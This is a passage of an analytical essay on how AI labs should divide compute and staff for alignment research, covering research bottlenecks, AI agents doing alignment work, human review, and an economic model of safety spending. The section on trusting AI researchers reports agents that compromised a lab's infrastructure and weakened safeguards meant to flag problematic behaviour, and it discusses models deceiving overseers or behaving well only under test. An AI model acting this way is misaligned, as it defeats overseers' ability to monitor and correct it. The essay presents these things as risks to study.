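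Beginners can struggle to find research jobs in AI safety. Garg wrote *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* after months of applying for short-term positions, mostly without success. One applicant's experience can't show how common this is, but it is consistent with a field that has too few research leads to supervise the people who want to join. If each lead can supervise four others, a lab that hires 100 junior researchers also needs 25 more leads. Raising salaries may help the lab hire leads from other employers, but that doesn't increase the number of leads in the field.

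### The evidence that ideas are scarce

Part of the apparent shortage of people is due to a lack of good questions. Africa (2026) argues in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* that the main bottleneck is turning vague concerns about alignment into precise questions that researchers can answer, and deciding which directions matter. Africa would stop funding extra capacity to carry out projects, because AI is quickly taking over that work. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, disputes the related assumption that alignment research will speed up in step with the abilities of the models doing it.

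How much money can help depends partly on how hard the problem is. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (evhub, 2025) considers most current language models pretty well aligned but remains very worried about future ones. His post, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, includes a graph by Chris Olah, also of Anthropic, that shows the possible difficulty of AI safety on a scale from trivial, through the steam engine and the Apollo program, to P versus NP and impossible. The Apollo engineers knew most of the relevant physics and needed a vast budget to apply it. Progress on P versus NP, an unsolved question about which problems computers can solve quickly, is limited much more by the lack of a method than by a lack of money. If alignment is like Apollo, a lab that spends 25 percent of its resources on safety might solve it much sooner than one that spends 5 percent. If it is like P versus NP,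 the extra money might fund many experiments that don't address the central difficulty.

Experienced researchers also disagree about which work has been worth doing. Braun (2026), in *Dan Braun's Shortform*, praised people who had taken risks on ambitious safety research that did not work out, and complained that jobs and funding favor safer choices. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research replied that mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out in detail how a model computes its answers, had probably been bad for the field because of what its researchers could have done instead. But he was glad that the Alignment Research Center had pursued its own ambitious research. If Shlegeris is right about interpretability, a lab that doubled its budget for this large and popular area would have slowed the field's progress, though cutting the budget would have been a mistake if he is wrong. More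 chips or staff would not settle the disagreement without some way to tell which work reduces risk.

New ideas also tend to get harder to find over time, as the earlier examples of drugs and computer chips suggest. Cunningham and colleagues, citing a study by Bloom and colleagues, report that a 1 percent larger stock of ideas speeds up new discoveries by well under 1 percent in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. If the figure is 0.3 percent, doubling the stock lets the same research effort add ideas about 23 percent faster, but the stock's percentage growth rate falls to 62 percent of what it was. AI also seems to need ever more research effort to keep improving at a steady rate. In Cunningham and colleagues' rough calibration, algorithmic efficiency has tripled each year, but so has research effort.

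Alignment may be so young that researchers are still finding the easy ideas, in which case falling research productivity would not matter much yet. Having no workable approach is a different problem. When ideas get harder to find, extra money still buys progress, though each advance costs more. But expanding existing projects may produce almost no progress if nobody has a method that could work on very capable models.

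### Time and access to models

Research also takes time that money can't fully replace. In Whitfill and Wu's model, the speed of progress is proportional to research effort raised to a power of 1 or less, where a power below 1 represents the penalty for doing more work in parallel. If the power is 0.5, a lab that increases its research effort tenfold achieves about 3.2 times as much in a year. If ideas don't get harder to find, the original team would achieve ten times as much in ten years as in one.

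Alignment research is slow partly because some steps have to happen in order. Suppose a project takes a year, with four months of waiting for experiments to run and eight months of planning them, writing code and interpreting the results. Even unlimited compute could only shorten it to eight months. More people might shorten it further, but they can't plan the third experiment until they have interpreted the second. Some people make a similar argument about whole fields. They think a demanding new science takes 30 to 40 years to mature, and alignment research is only about 10 to 15 years old. This history is a weak guide because few past fields had as much money or as many capable research tools, but it is a reason to doubt that a lab could make up for a late start by spending more.

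Outside testers have had even less time. Some told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks to study a model before its release (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). They often share a single connection to the model, and its usage limits prevent large evaluations. Compute costs are also rising because the tests are getting bigger. One company, EquiStamp, would have to buy undisclosed software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each to build a harder hacking test.

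A larger grant would cover software fixes and some of the compute, but only the lab can provide another two weeks with an unreleased model. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testers depend on voluntary access and therefore have to stay on good terms with the companies. Interpretability researchers outside a lab also cannot examine a model's internal activity through a connection that returns only text. They can use downloadable models instead, but will not be able to study a problem that appears first in the strongest private models. The lab's own safety team usually has better access, so the same $10 million may achieve more inside the lab than outside. Outside researchers are more independent, which matters most for testing the lab's own claims.

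### Finding the scarce input

A lab could randomly vary staff as well as compute budgets, extending the earlier idea, but Cunningham and colleagues consider such experiments expensive. As a much cheaper substitute, they suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with twice both. They propose this for AI research in general, but a lab could ask its safety teams the same questions. The table gives invented answers and a reasonable interpretation of each.

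| Twice the compute | Twice the researchers | Twice both | Probable limit | What to fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +67% | +11% | +100% | Compute | More chips for the existing staff |
| +11% | +67% | +100% | People | Hiring, training and research leads |
| +33% | +33% | +100% | Both together | Chips and staff in step |
| +5% | +5% | +10% | Ideas, time or access | New approaches, an earlier start or better access |

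Only the question about doubling both compute and people can reveal a shortage of something else, such as ideas. If doubling both would speed up a team's progress by only 10 percent, the team doesn't mainly need a bigger budget.

This survey can identify a scarce input, but it measures the elasticity poorly. When the inputs are balanced, doubling compute raises output by 33 percent if the elasticity is 0.5 and by 46 percent if it is 2, and few managers could guess accurately enough to tell those apart. The difference would be clear after a tenfold increase, which would raise output by 82 percent or 333 percent, but few managers have experience of one. The lab should also check the answers against its records. Approved experiments that wait weeks for chips suggest a shortage of compute, while unused chips alongside long-standing vacancies suggest a shortage of people. A team that has both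 chips and staff but keeps changing its research plan may be short of ideas.

The lab should survey each team separately. If an oversight team needs chips and a theory team needs people, averaging their answers would make chips and people look equally scarce. If the lab then gave each team a little more of both, the theory team would get chips it can't use.

The better purchase also depends on price. Suppose a safety team at the invented lab expects to progress 40 percent faster with twice the compute and 30 percent faster with twice the researchers. If this team is the lab's whole safety staff, $100 million a year buys 19 percent more chips or 50 percent more researchers. If the effect of each percentage increase stays about the same, the chips would speed up progress by about 9 percent and the researchers by about 17 percent. The lab should hire, provided it can find 100 suitable people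 at $1 million each.

If compute limits alignment progress, the lab should give safety research a larger share of its chips, which it can do without changing the safety share of its staff. If people are the limit, the lab should add chips only once it has researchers to use them, and its hiring budget should include time for senior researchers to train new ones. If time is the limit, the lab can start safety projects earlier or slow capability research.

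When ideas are the limit, exploring new approaches can take little compute but many researchers. Suppose the invented lab sets up 20 two-person teams to try different approaches and gives each team 50 chips. The teams use 1,000 chips, about 3 percent of the lab's safety compute, but 40 researchers, a fifth of its safety staff. If each approach has an independent 5 percent chance of working, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one does. But if all 20 rely on the same assumption and it is wrong, they all fail, so the lab should choose teams that disagree about how alignment could work.

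## What changes when AI systems do the alignment research

A lab that can't hire enough alignment researchers may be able to make up some of the shortfall with AI agents running on its own chips. Agents are models that carry out long tasks, such as writing code or running experiments, with little supervision, and they already do part of the research at frontier labs. When agents do much of the work, a lab needs compute for labor as well as for experiments, so the share of its compute that goes to safety is close to the share of its labor that goes to safety.

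At the invented lab, safety has 20 percent of the research staff but only 6 percent of the research compute. OpenAI's agents did an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day in October, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). If the invented lab's agents did as much per researcher and safety got 6 percent of that work, safety would have 200 people and the equivalent of 342 full-time agents, or 8 percent of the lab's total labor. With ten times as many agents, that share would fall to 6.2 percent even if no one left the safety team.

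Managers can also reassign agents much faster than they can hire people. Suppose 50 of the lab's 1,000 researchers, or 5 percent, work on alignment, and they have 5 percent of the agents, equivalent to 285 working full-time. The lab then assigns half of all its agents to alignment, raising that number to 2,850. If an agent's workday is worth as much as a person's, alignment labor grows almost ninefold, from the equivalent of 335 people to 2,900. If it is worth a fifth as much, alignment labor still grows almost sixfold.

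A lab can move chips between projects within a week. OpenAI's September 2026 report, *Research acceleration*, says that the company restricted work on its Astra models on August 7. Within a week, the compute used for reinforcement learning on Astra fell by 59 percent, and other models took up about 85 percent of the compute it lost. But those chips mostly moved from one kind of model training to another. Moving them to alignment would help only if there were alignment tasks ready for the agents.

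### How much research AI did in 2026

OpenAI published a second report in November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). It estimates how often agents finish a task without human help, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results:

| Task | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
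| Would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25 percent of tasks that involved writing code to run and serve models. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so better models may not account for all of the improvement.

In October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day at customer prices, up from a little over $600 in mid-August. At the 90th percentile, daily use rose from about $7,000 to $23,000. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* reports a trend in the company's data that fits these figures. Over 250 working days, $2,400 a day comes to $600,000 a year, more than half of what a researcher costs at the invented lab. But spending can rise because researchers switch to more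 expensive models, and a long-running agent may produce little of value. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's researchers still complained about "AI slop" and the agents' research judgment.

OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their agents. The median answer was 40 percent of their team's headcount or 30 percent of its compute. If output is proportional to headcount, a team that would accept the headcount cut thinks agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. Anthropic's staff gave a much higher estimate in March 2026. The median of 130 respondents was that they produced four times as much with the company's best model as they would without AI. By the same arithmetic, a team that believed this should be willing to give up three quarters of its people. Anthropic expected the true gain to be somewhat lower, and Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually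 made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers it very unlikely that AI was as useful as having every employee work four times as fast.

Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. Anthropic weights tasks by how long people would work on them, and Claude supplies some of the ratings. The disputed 12 percent figure from July is either the share of Anthropic's research compute that went to AI-driven research or the share of compute for AI-driven research that went to safety. Safety received 6 percent of research compute overall, so if the second reading is right, safety was already using AI researchers more heavily than other teams.

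METR's assessment is the most detailed outside evidence about how this affects the pace of progress. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice its rate from March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration, which implies that without AI, Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before.

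The estimate relies on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure drops to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR had no control group, and it found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. But Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

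Anthropic said in a public report in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says METR calculated from the private version of that report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

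None of these figures measures how much AI speeds up alignment research. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR reached a conclusion. The number of workweeks OpenAI counts as contributions to safety and alignment rose 77 percent from January to September. OpenAI links the increase to new hires, staff who moved into safety, and the aftermath of the Hugging Face incident.

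AI may speed up alignment research less than capability research because fewer alignment tasks have a clear score. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. The average speedup rose from about 3x in May 2025 to about 52x in April 2026, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4x. A model can try thousands of changes to such code and keep the ones that make it faster, but there is no comparable measure of how honest a future model will be.

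If AI doubles the speed of capability research but makes alignment research only 1.5 times as fast, alignment research will fall behind at a lab that keeps dividing its resources in the same proportions. Under the square-root assumption, the invented lab would need about 1.8 times as much safety compute to make up the difference, which would raise the safety share of its research compute from 6 to nearly 11 percent.

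### An alignment experiment run by agents

In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which Claude agents did an open-ended alignment project. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the project's question as whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People may one day face the same problem with AI systems more capable than they are.

The result is measured by how much of the gap a method recovers between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers recovered about 23 percent of the gap in roughly a week. The agents, which proposed and tested hypotheses and shared findings with other agents working in parallel, recovered 97 percent. If the weak supervisor were 60 percent accurate and the strong model trained on correct answers were 80 percent accurate, the humans' result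 would mean about 64.6 percent accuracy and the agents' result 79.4 percent.

The agents worked for 800 hours and used about $18,000 of compute, or $22.50 an hour. Two people at the invented lab would cost about $38,000 for a week, so the agents cost less than half as much, and they did far better. But the agents had about ten times as many working hours, so the comparison doesn't show that an agent does better than a person per hour of work.

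The agents' result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and many alignment questions have no such rubric. An agent that optimizes a score for 800 hours may find something that works only in the test setting, and no one could tell from the score alone. The experiment is good evidence that agents can search for solutions to a well-defined alignment problem, but much weaker evidence that they can produce a method a lab could rely on.

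Anthropic has also tested whether models can choose a research direction. It collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed models only the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, preferred the best model's suggestion to the human's 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. The increase suggests that agents' judgment is improving. The 64 percent doesn't show that the model has better judgment than the researchers, because Anthropic picked moments when the human choice could be improved.

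### Saving compute for better AI researchers

If AI systems will soon be much better at research, an alignment team might get more from its resources by waiting to spend them. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and points out that such a system could also do alignment research. Work that takes today's agents many attempts might then take only one.

Chip-hours can't be stored, so a team that wants to save them has to lend them. Suppose the invented lab's safety team lends 20,000 of its 30,000 chips to capability research for a year, then gets the same number back for a year on top of its usual allocation. If each chip does four times as much useful alignment work by then, the loan looks well worth making. The lab can also return the chips easily, since 20,000 chips are 2 percent of its compute now but only 0.5 percent after a year of fourfold growth.

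But if the safety share stays constant, the team's own allocation will also quadruple. With four times as many chips, each doing four times as much, the team will have 16 times as much agent work next year even without the loan. If progress grows with the square root of that work, each additional unit of work will add only a quarter as much progress as it does now, which cancels the fourfold gain in work per chip. Saving chips helps in this example only if the team expects its share to shrink. If it would otherwise still have 30,000 chips next year, the returned chips would achieve about twice as much as they do today.

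Lending has two other drawbacks. Another 20,000 chips would speed up capability research by about 2 percent, so a milestone one year away would arrive about a week sooner. Alignment research also might not get the chips back in time, either because the lab keeps them, perhaps after a competitor releases a stronger model, or because dangerous models arrive before the year is over.

Before better AI researchers arrive, a lab also needs to learn how often its agents make mistakes, which kinds of mistakes its reviewers miss, and whether results from small models hold for large ones. If it waits until it has thousands of excellent agents to start finding out, it can't safely use their work until it has the answers. The lab should therefore put money early into methods for checking, and can leave routine experiments for better agents to do later. In Gan's model, it is also better to move compute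 to safety early, though more because of how safety knowledge accumulates.

Labs could also give alignment teams better AI researchers by letting them use each new model first. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days during which a lab could not use a much more capable model to improve the capabilities of future models, though his wording would still allow alignment research. Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that such a period, if it began in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic has committed to trying a 14-day period. The drawback of early access is that alignment researchers would rely on the model the lab has had the least time to test.

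### Human review as the limit

Agents can produce results faster than people can check them. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck in AI development if people can't read code as fast as Claude writes it.

After the hypothetical lab reassigns half of its agents, its 50 alignment researchers receive 2,850 agent workdays of output every day. If checking one agent workday takes an hour and the researchers do nothing else, they can check 400 in an eight-hour day, which leaves 86 percent of the output unchecked. At the starting point, people checked everything. The agents' output has since grown tenfold, but the amount of checked work has grown by only 40 percent.

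A version of this problem already exists in mathematics, where a computer can verify a formal proof line by line. OpenAI released a large set of AI-generated results on October 6, 2026. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it, and revised 14 others.

Alignment results are harder to check than proofs. Suppose an AI agent reports that a new training method makes models honest. Reviewers can test the method on today's models, but the lab needs it to work on later ones, which may be able to recognize a test and behave well only during it. A reviewer could find no mistake in the code, the statistics or the write-up and approve a method that fails on those later models.

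One reply is that AI can do much of the checking too. Claude now reviews every proposed change to Anthropic's code, and the company found that this review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. This saves human time, but the other two thirds would have got through. A lab can measure the miss rate for research by planting known errors. If AI reviewers catch 80 of 100 planted errors, people can expect them to miss about one in five errors of that kind, and can focus their own checking on the kinds that AI reviewers miss most often. But a lab learns little this way about mistakes that nobody has thought to plant.

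Labs can also choose research that is easy to check. The weak supervision experiment had a score, so nobody had to read 800 hours of work to see that the agents had beaten the human researchers. People could then check whether the method was useful in practice by testing it on a larger model, which exposed its limits. A lab that gave agents only such problems would avoid much of the bottleneck. But it would neglect vague questions, such as what it means for a system to share someone's values, which may be more important.

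### Whether a lab can trust its AI researchers

A more serious objection is that a model able to solve alignment can't be trusted to do so. If the model is weaker than the best human researchers, it probably can't solve a problem they haven't solved. If it is much stronger and has goals of its own, it could give the lab a flawed method that protects those goals, so the lab would need to have solved alignment already before it could trust the model's solution.

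Recent incidents make this worry less hypothetical. OpenAI discovered in July 2026 that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and in October it reported that two internal coding agents had weakened the safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behavior, according to EconoTimes. These incidents show that agents with routine access to a lab's systems can interfere with its safeguards, though they don't show that the agents were trying to sabotage alignment research.

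Copies of the same model are likely to share the same flaws, so adding more agents doesn't solve the problem. A thousand copies might all approve a biased result that human reviewers with different backgrounds might catch. Using models from several developers, or an older model that the lab understands better, would help as long as they don't share the flaw.

Defenders of automated alignment research reply that a model doesn't need to solve the whole problem at once. Its abilities are uneven, as OpenAI's success rates show, and a model could be very good at running experiments but unable to deceive its overseers for long. It might then help researchers align a slightly stronger model, which could help with the next. But errors can accumulate. If each step has an independent 95 percent chance of being sound, the chance that ten steps are all sound is only about 60 percent, so the lab needs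 either very reliable checks or a way to repair earlier mistakes.

People also disagree about how long alignment research will take. Lifland doubts that researchers are within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI speeding up safety research, and thinks many years of slowdown are needed. OpenAI hopes automated research will help solve alignment, but says it does not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely. On the weekend it published its September report, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

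The objection applies most strongly to handing the whole problem to a very capable model and accepting its answer, and much less to using agents to run experiments that people can repeat. The evidence from 2026 supports the second use, but nobody has yet shown that agents can do alignment research that people can't check.

### A budget for research and a budget for checking

Automation raises the amount that a lab can usefully spend on alignment. With only human researchers, the hypothetical lab's 200 safety staff might have no use for 250,000 chips. If many of those chips run AI agents that do research, the same allocation also supplies the missing labor. A shortage of people is then a weaker reason to give safety a small share of compute, and the share of staff who work on safety becomes a poor guide to how much labor safety gets.

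The extra labor is useful only if the lab can check it, so checking needs its own budget. Suppose checking a result costs $1,000, including people's time, and the lab has $100 million for producing and checking results:

| Cost of producing a result | Share of budget for checking | Checked results |
|---|---|---|
| $3,000 | 25% | 25,000 |
| $1,500 | 40% | 40,000 |
| $750 | 57% | 57,000 |

As agents become cheaper, checking takes a larger share of the budget. When the cost of producing a result falls to a quarter, the number of checked results only slightly more than doubles. Halving the cost of checking would then help more than halving the cost of agents again.

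Some checks will also need far more compute than the research itself. If the invented lab repeated the agents' $18,000 project on a production-scale model, using 10,000 chips for a week, the test would cost about $3.4 million. A lab that budgeted only for the agents could collect hundreds of promising results but be unable to test which ones work on the models it plans to release. A separate budget for these tests also makes it harder for managers to spend the money on more agents when a deadline approaches.

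## Whether customers or capability research should give up the compute, and when

A bigger safety program needs chips for its agents, checks and large experiments. Apart from using idle machines, a lab can take those chips from its customers or from capability research. If the invented lab takes 100,000 chips from customers, they lose a fifth of their compute, but the next model still arrives on time. If it takes the chips from capability research, customers keep their current service but wait longer for better models, because the research runs about 11 percent slower under the square-root assumption.

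A slower schedule also gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability, but the lab spends longer running models that may already be dangerous. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, compares taking compute from customers with taking it from capability research by how much each reduces risk for a given loss of service to customers.

### How the model works

The model covers a takeoff period, from when AI automates coding to when it outperforms top human experts. At what Gan calls full speed, the lab uses 50 percent of its compute for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for customers, and the period lasts 18 months.

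Capability, F, rises from 0 to 1 at this speed:

dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^ε

K is the lab's total compute, x is the share used for capability research, and the elasticity ε is one half. The factor φ(F), which represents how much a model of capability F helps with research, rises tenfold over the period.

Suppose the lab halves its research share to 25 percent, so that research runs at 1/√2 of its former speed with the same total compute and the same model. Total compute doubles every six months, so its square root doubles every twelve, and the research effort accumulated by month t at full speed is proportional to 2^(t/12) − 1. Over 18 months that comes to 1.83. The slowed lab needs √2 times as much on the same scale:

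2^(t/12) − 1 = 1.83 × √2 = 2.59, so t = 22.1 months

Halving the research share therefore delays completion by 4.1 months. The factor φ(F) drops out because the lab passes through the same levels of capability either way. The delay would be 7.5 months if compute did not grow, but growth shortens it because the slowed lab does its later work with more chips.

Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, which scales down all later hazard:

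hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

h is state risk, the monthly danger of having models at a given capability level, and k is step risk, the danger of each gain in capability. Slower progress adds state risk but no step risk. At full speed, each makes up half of the total hazard.

At a 5 percent safety share, S grows by 0.086 a month, so the lab takes about eight months to learn enough to halve every later hazard. At a share of s percent, the lab learns 0.5 + 0.5 × √(s/5) times as fast as it does at 5 percent. The first 0.5 is learning that needs no dedicated compute.

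A regulator then chooses the shares that minimize the probability of catastrophe, within two limits. No level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late, because a rival might overtake the lab. In the baseline, customers may lose at most 11.5 percent of the service they would otherwise have received over the 18 months. The value of service grows with the square root of customers' compute, so cutting their compute by 22 percent reaches that limit. Their share falls from 45 to 35.2 percent, which raises the safety share to 14.77 percent. Halving later hazard then takes about six months instead of eight.

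### Which source costs less

A constant safety share of 14.77 percent lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 58 percent. The table compares ways to fund one more percentage point. It uses Gan's figures, with service losses converted to percentages of the 18-month total.

| Source of the extra point | Cut in cumulative hazard | Service lost | Hazard cut per 1% of service |
|---|---|---|---|
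| Customers | 0.033 | 1.26% | 0.026 |
| Capability research, if customers can later use its chips | 0.041 | 2.11% | 0.019 |
| Capability research, if they can't | 0.041 | 1.18% | 0.035 |

Taking the percentage point of compute from capability research instead of customers removes 25 percent more hazard, because safety knowledge has more time to build up. But it also delays completion by 0.11 months, or about three days. How much value that delay loses depends on whether the research chips can serve customers as soon as the takeoff period ends and capability research no longer needs them. If they can, the customer share rises from 35.2 to 95 percent and the service becomes 64 percent more valuable, so each day of delay postpones a large gain. If they can't, the share returns only to 45 percent and the service becomes 13 percent more valuable, so the delay matters much less.

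Taking compute from customers and taking it from capability research cause the lab equal losses when customers would get 63.5 percent of compute after completion. The lab should take the next chips from customers if their share would be higher, and from capability research if it would be lower. Anthropic's stock-market filing gives some support to both cases, because the company calls its compute fungible but also warns that leased or dedicated infrastructure may prove poorly suited to its needs.

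The larger the safety program, the stronger the case for taking its compute from capability research, because each additional chip taken from customers is a greater loss to them than the last. If the regulator lets customers lose about 30 percent of their service, they keep only 22 percent of compute. Beyond that point, taking chips from capability research is the smaller loss, even if customers could have used all of those chips later.

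Slowing down could also increase risk. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) points out that if today's technology already carries some risk each year, halting progress makes a catastrophe almost certain in the long run. Faster progress shortens the time spent at each dangerous level. The 2025 version concludes that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically above zero and may be high.

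Gan's model includes this exposure, but in the baseline the benefit of extra learning time is more than five times as large. But if safety research were less than about 16 percent as productive as Gan assumes, taking chips from capability research would remove less hazard than taking the same number from customers.

### What Anthropic's accounts imply

Gan argues that Anthropic would lose less by taking the compute from capability research than from customers. By Gan's reading of the filing, uses other than serving paying customers took at least 62 percent of the company's compute spending in 2025 and at least 73 percent in the first half of 2026. In the model, capability research should give up the compute whenever its share is above 64 percent, even if customers could later use every chip, because one percentage point is a smaller part of a larger research budget. Taking one point from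 a 50 percent share delays completion by about 3.4 days, compared with about 2.3 days for a 73 percent share.

Anthropic's customers already want more compute than they can get, partly because the company uses some of its chips for research to stay ahead of rivals. Gan therefore thinks a regulator concerned about catastrophe would cut that research before rationing customers further.

However, the 73 percent includes free users, internal use and some safety work. If these took more than 9 percentage points, capability research would be below the 64 percent line. Gan also cites estimates that research and development took about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 but about half in 2025. The best place for a lab to take compute from could therefore change within a year.

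The answer is even more sensitive to how quickly extra service loses value for customers. If value grows with the fourth root of service instead of the square root, the chips should always come from capability research. If it grows with service to the power 0.75, they should come from customers, even when customers could never use the research chips. Gan cites estimates that a 1 percent price cut raises demand for language-model output by just over 1 percent in the short run, while the square-root assumption implies 2 percent. This suggests that extra service loses value faster than in the baseline, which favors taking chips from capability research. Customers may respond more strongly in the long run, however.

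Gan's conclusion about Anthropic is plausible because the accounts and the demand estimates both support it. The conclusion also qualifies the earlier finding that cutting capability research lowers the final risk by less than one percentage point, which assumes a 50 percent research share. With a 65 percent share and chips that can't later serve customers, cutting capability research as well lowers the risk by 8.5 points.

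### Why the model favors early spending

In the baseline, the timing of safety work matters more than the source of its compute. All the plans below except full speed reduce service to customers by the same 11.5 percent and leave capability research at 50 percent.

| Plan | Safety share | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 5% | 75% |
| Constant | 14.8% | 57.7% |
| Two stages | 25.8%, then 5% | 52.1% |
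| Twelve stages | More than a third at first, falling to 5% | 51.0% |

In the scenario that starts at 25 percent risk, the constant share lowers the risk to 16 percent and the twelve-stage plan lowers it to 14 percent.

The "early" stage of the two-stage plan covers most of the takeoff period. The plan switches when the lab is 30 percent of the way to the final level of capability, which takes about 12 of the 18 months because progress accelerates. By then, the extra knowledge has cut all later hazard almost in half compared with full speed. With the constant share, the reduction is only 31 percent at that point and 43 percent at the end.

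The extra knowledge has to come before the danger. In Gan's scenario, when development runs at full speed, three quarters of the hazard comes in the second half of capability development, which takes only about the last three months. A discovery in month 17 would come too late to prevent much of that hazard.

Safety work also takes less service from customers when it is done early. After a year, the lab has four times as many chips, so moving 1 percent of its compute from customers to safety takes away about twice as much service as at the start, even before counting improvements in the models. That 1 percent produces no more safety learning than it did a year earlier, because Gan makes learning depend on the share of compute rather than the number of chips. This alone makes the best ratio of safety compute to customer compute fall by about 10 percent a month.

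Under the earlier proposal to reach a 25 percent safety share at 205 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the share keeps rising as AI approaches the level of top human experts. By then, the best plans in Gan's model that take compute from customers have already returned to 5 percent.

### Why growth models favor later spending

Economists who study risk over much longer periods have found that the share of resources spent on safety should rise as a society gets richer. *Life and Growth* (Jones, 2016) shows that under standard assumptions the value of life may grow faster than consumption, so people become willing to give up more consumption for safety.

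A 2013 draft by Jones explains this with a game of Russian roulette. Each generation can do research that raises its consumption by a fraction g, but with a small probability π the research kills it. The research is worthwhile if, approximately:

g > π/(1 − π) × v

Here v is the value of a period of life, as a multiple of consumption in that period. Suppose π is 0.2 percent and v starts at 4. Research is then worthwhile only if it raises consumption by at least 0.8 percent. Under one common assumption about how extra consumption loses value, v rises to 9 when consumption doubles and to 19 when it doubles again, which raises the threshold to 1.8 percent and then to 3.8 percent. If research always raises consumption by 2 percent, people should stop the research soon after consumption has doubled. In a fuller version of the model, research can also save lives, and a richer society moves its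 scientists and workers toward that work if extra consumption loses value quickly enough.

Aschenbrenner (2019), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, an early draft of the paper later written with Trammell, extends the argument to catastrophes that threaten everyone. With simpler letters than the original, the hazard is:

hazard = constant × C^a × H^(−b)

C is total consumption and H is total safety goods. If a is larger than b, growth with a fixed safety share steadily raises the hazard. With the illustrative values a = 0.4 and b = 0.3, doubling both consumption and safety raises it by 7 percent. A fixed share eventually fails in this case, so society should keep moving people into safety work. In Aschenbrenner's example, the share of workers producing safety goods rises from 5 percent today to nearly all in the distant future, while the hazard rises for a time and then falls.

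Gan attributes the difference in timing to three assumptions. First, Gan's limit on lost service counts each unit equally whenever it is lost, while in the growth models extra consumption matters less to people who are already rich. Second, the danger in Gan's model ends with the takeoff period, so safety knowledge gained later is useful for less time. Third, safety learning in Gan's model depends on the share of compute, while in the growth models a larger economy can produce more safety with the same share of its workers.

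The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Aschenbrenner's example covers centuries and Gan's covers 18 months. A society could raise its safety spending for decades while its labs did most of their extra safety work early in a takeoff.

Both approaches also assume that someone can carry out the best plan. Carl Shulman, quoted in the comments on the forum post *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, objects that Aschenbrenner treats risk policy as one decision made by the whole world. Gan assumes a regulator who sees how the lab uses its compute and can enforce any division of it.

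The assumption about learning may be the weakest part of the case for early spending. In Gan's baseline, capability research gets faster as compute grows and models improve, but safety research gets neither benefit. Gan shows that delaying safety research could be worthwhile only if better models made it more than 3.2 times as productive by the end of the period. If the hazard follows its full-speed pattern, even a tenfold improvement would not by itself justify delay. But if safety research also gained from growing compute as capability research does, Gan's formulas imply that the best ratio of safety compute to customer compute would rise for about the first 15 months.

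The case for early spending is weaker if AI agents become excellent alignment researchers during the takeoff, but the lab would still need to develop ways to check their work before then.

### Choosing a fixed share in advance

A regulator may have to set safety's share of compute before anyone knows how well safety research works. Gan tests this with the 13 sets of assumptions described earlier. In the ten without spillovers into capability, the best division fixed in advance leaves the risk at most 0.28 percentage points higher than the best constant division a fully informed regulator could choose. The service customers lose under a given division doesn't depend on how well safety research works, so the same divisions stay within the limit on lost service in all ten cases, and nearly the same one is always best. At the baseline limit, the best division fixed in advance gives safety 14.5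 percent if research chips can later serve customers. If they can't, it gives safety 14 percent and cuts capability research to 41 percent.

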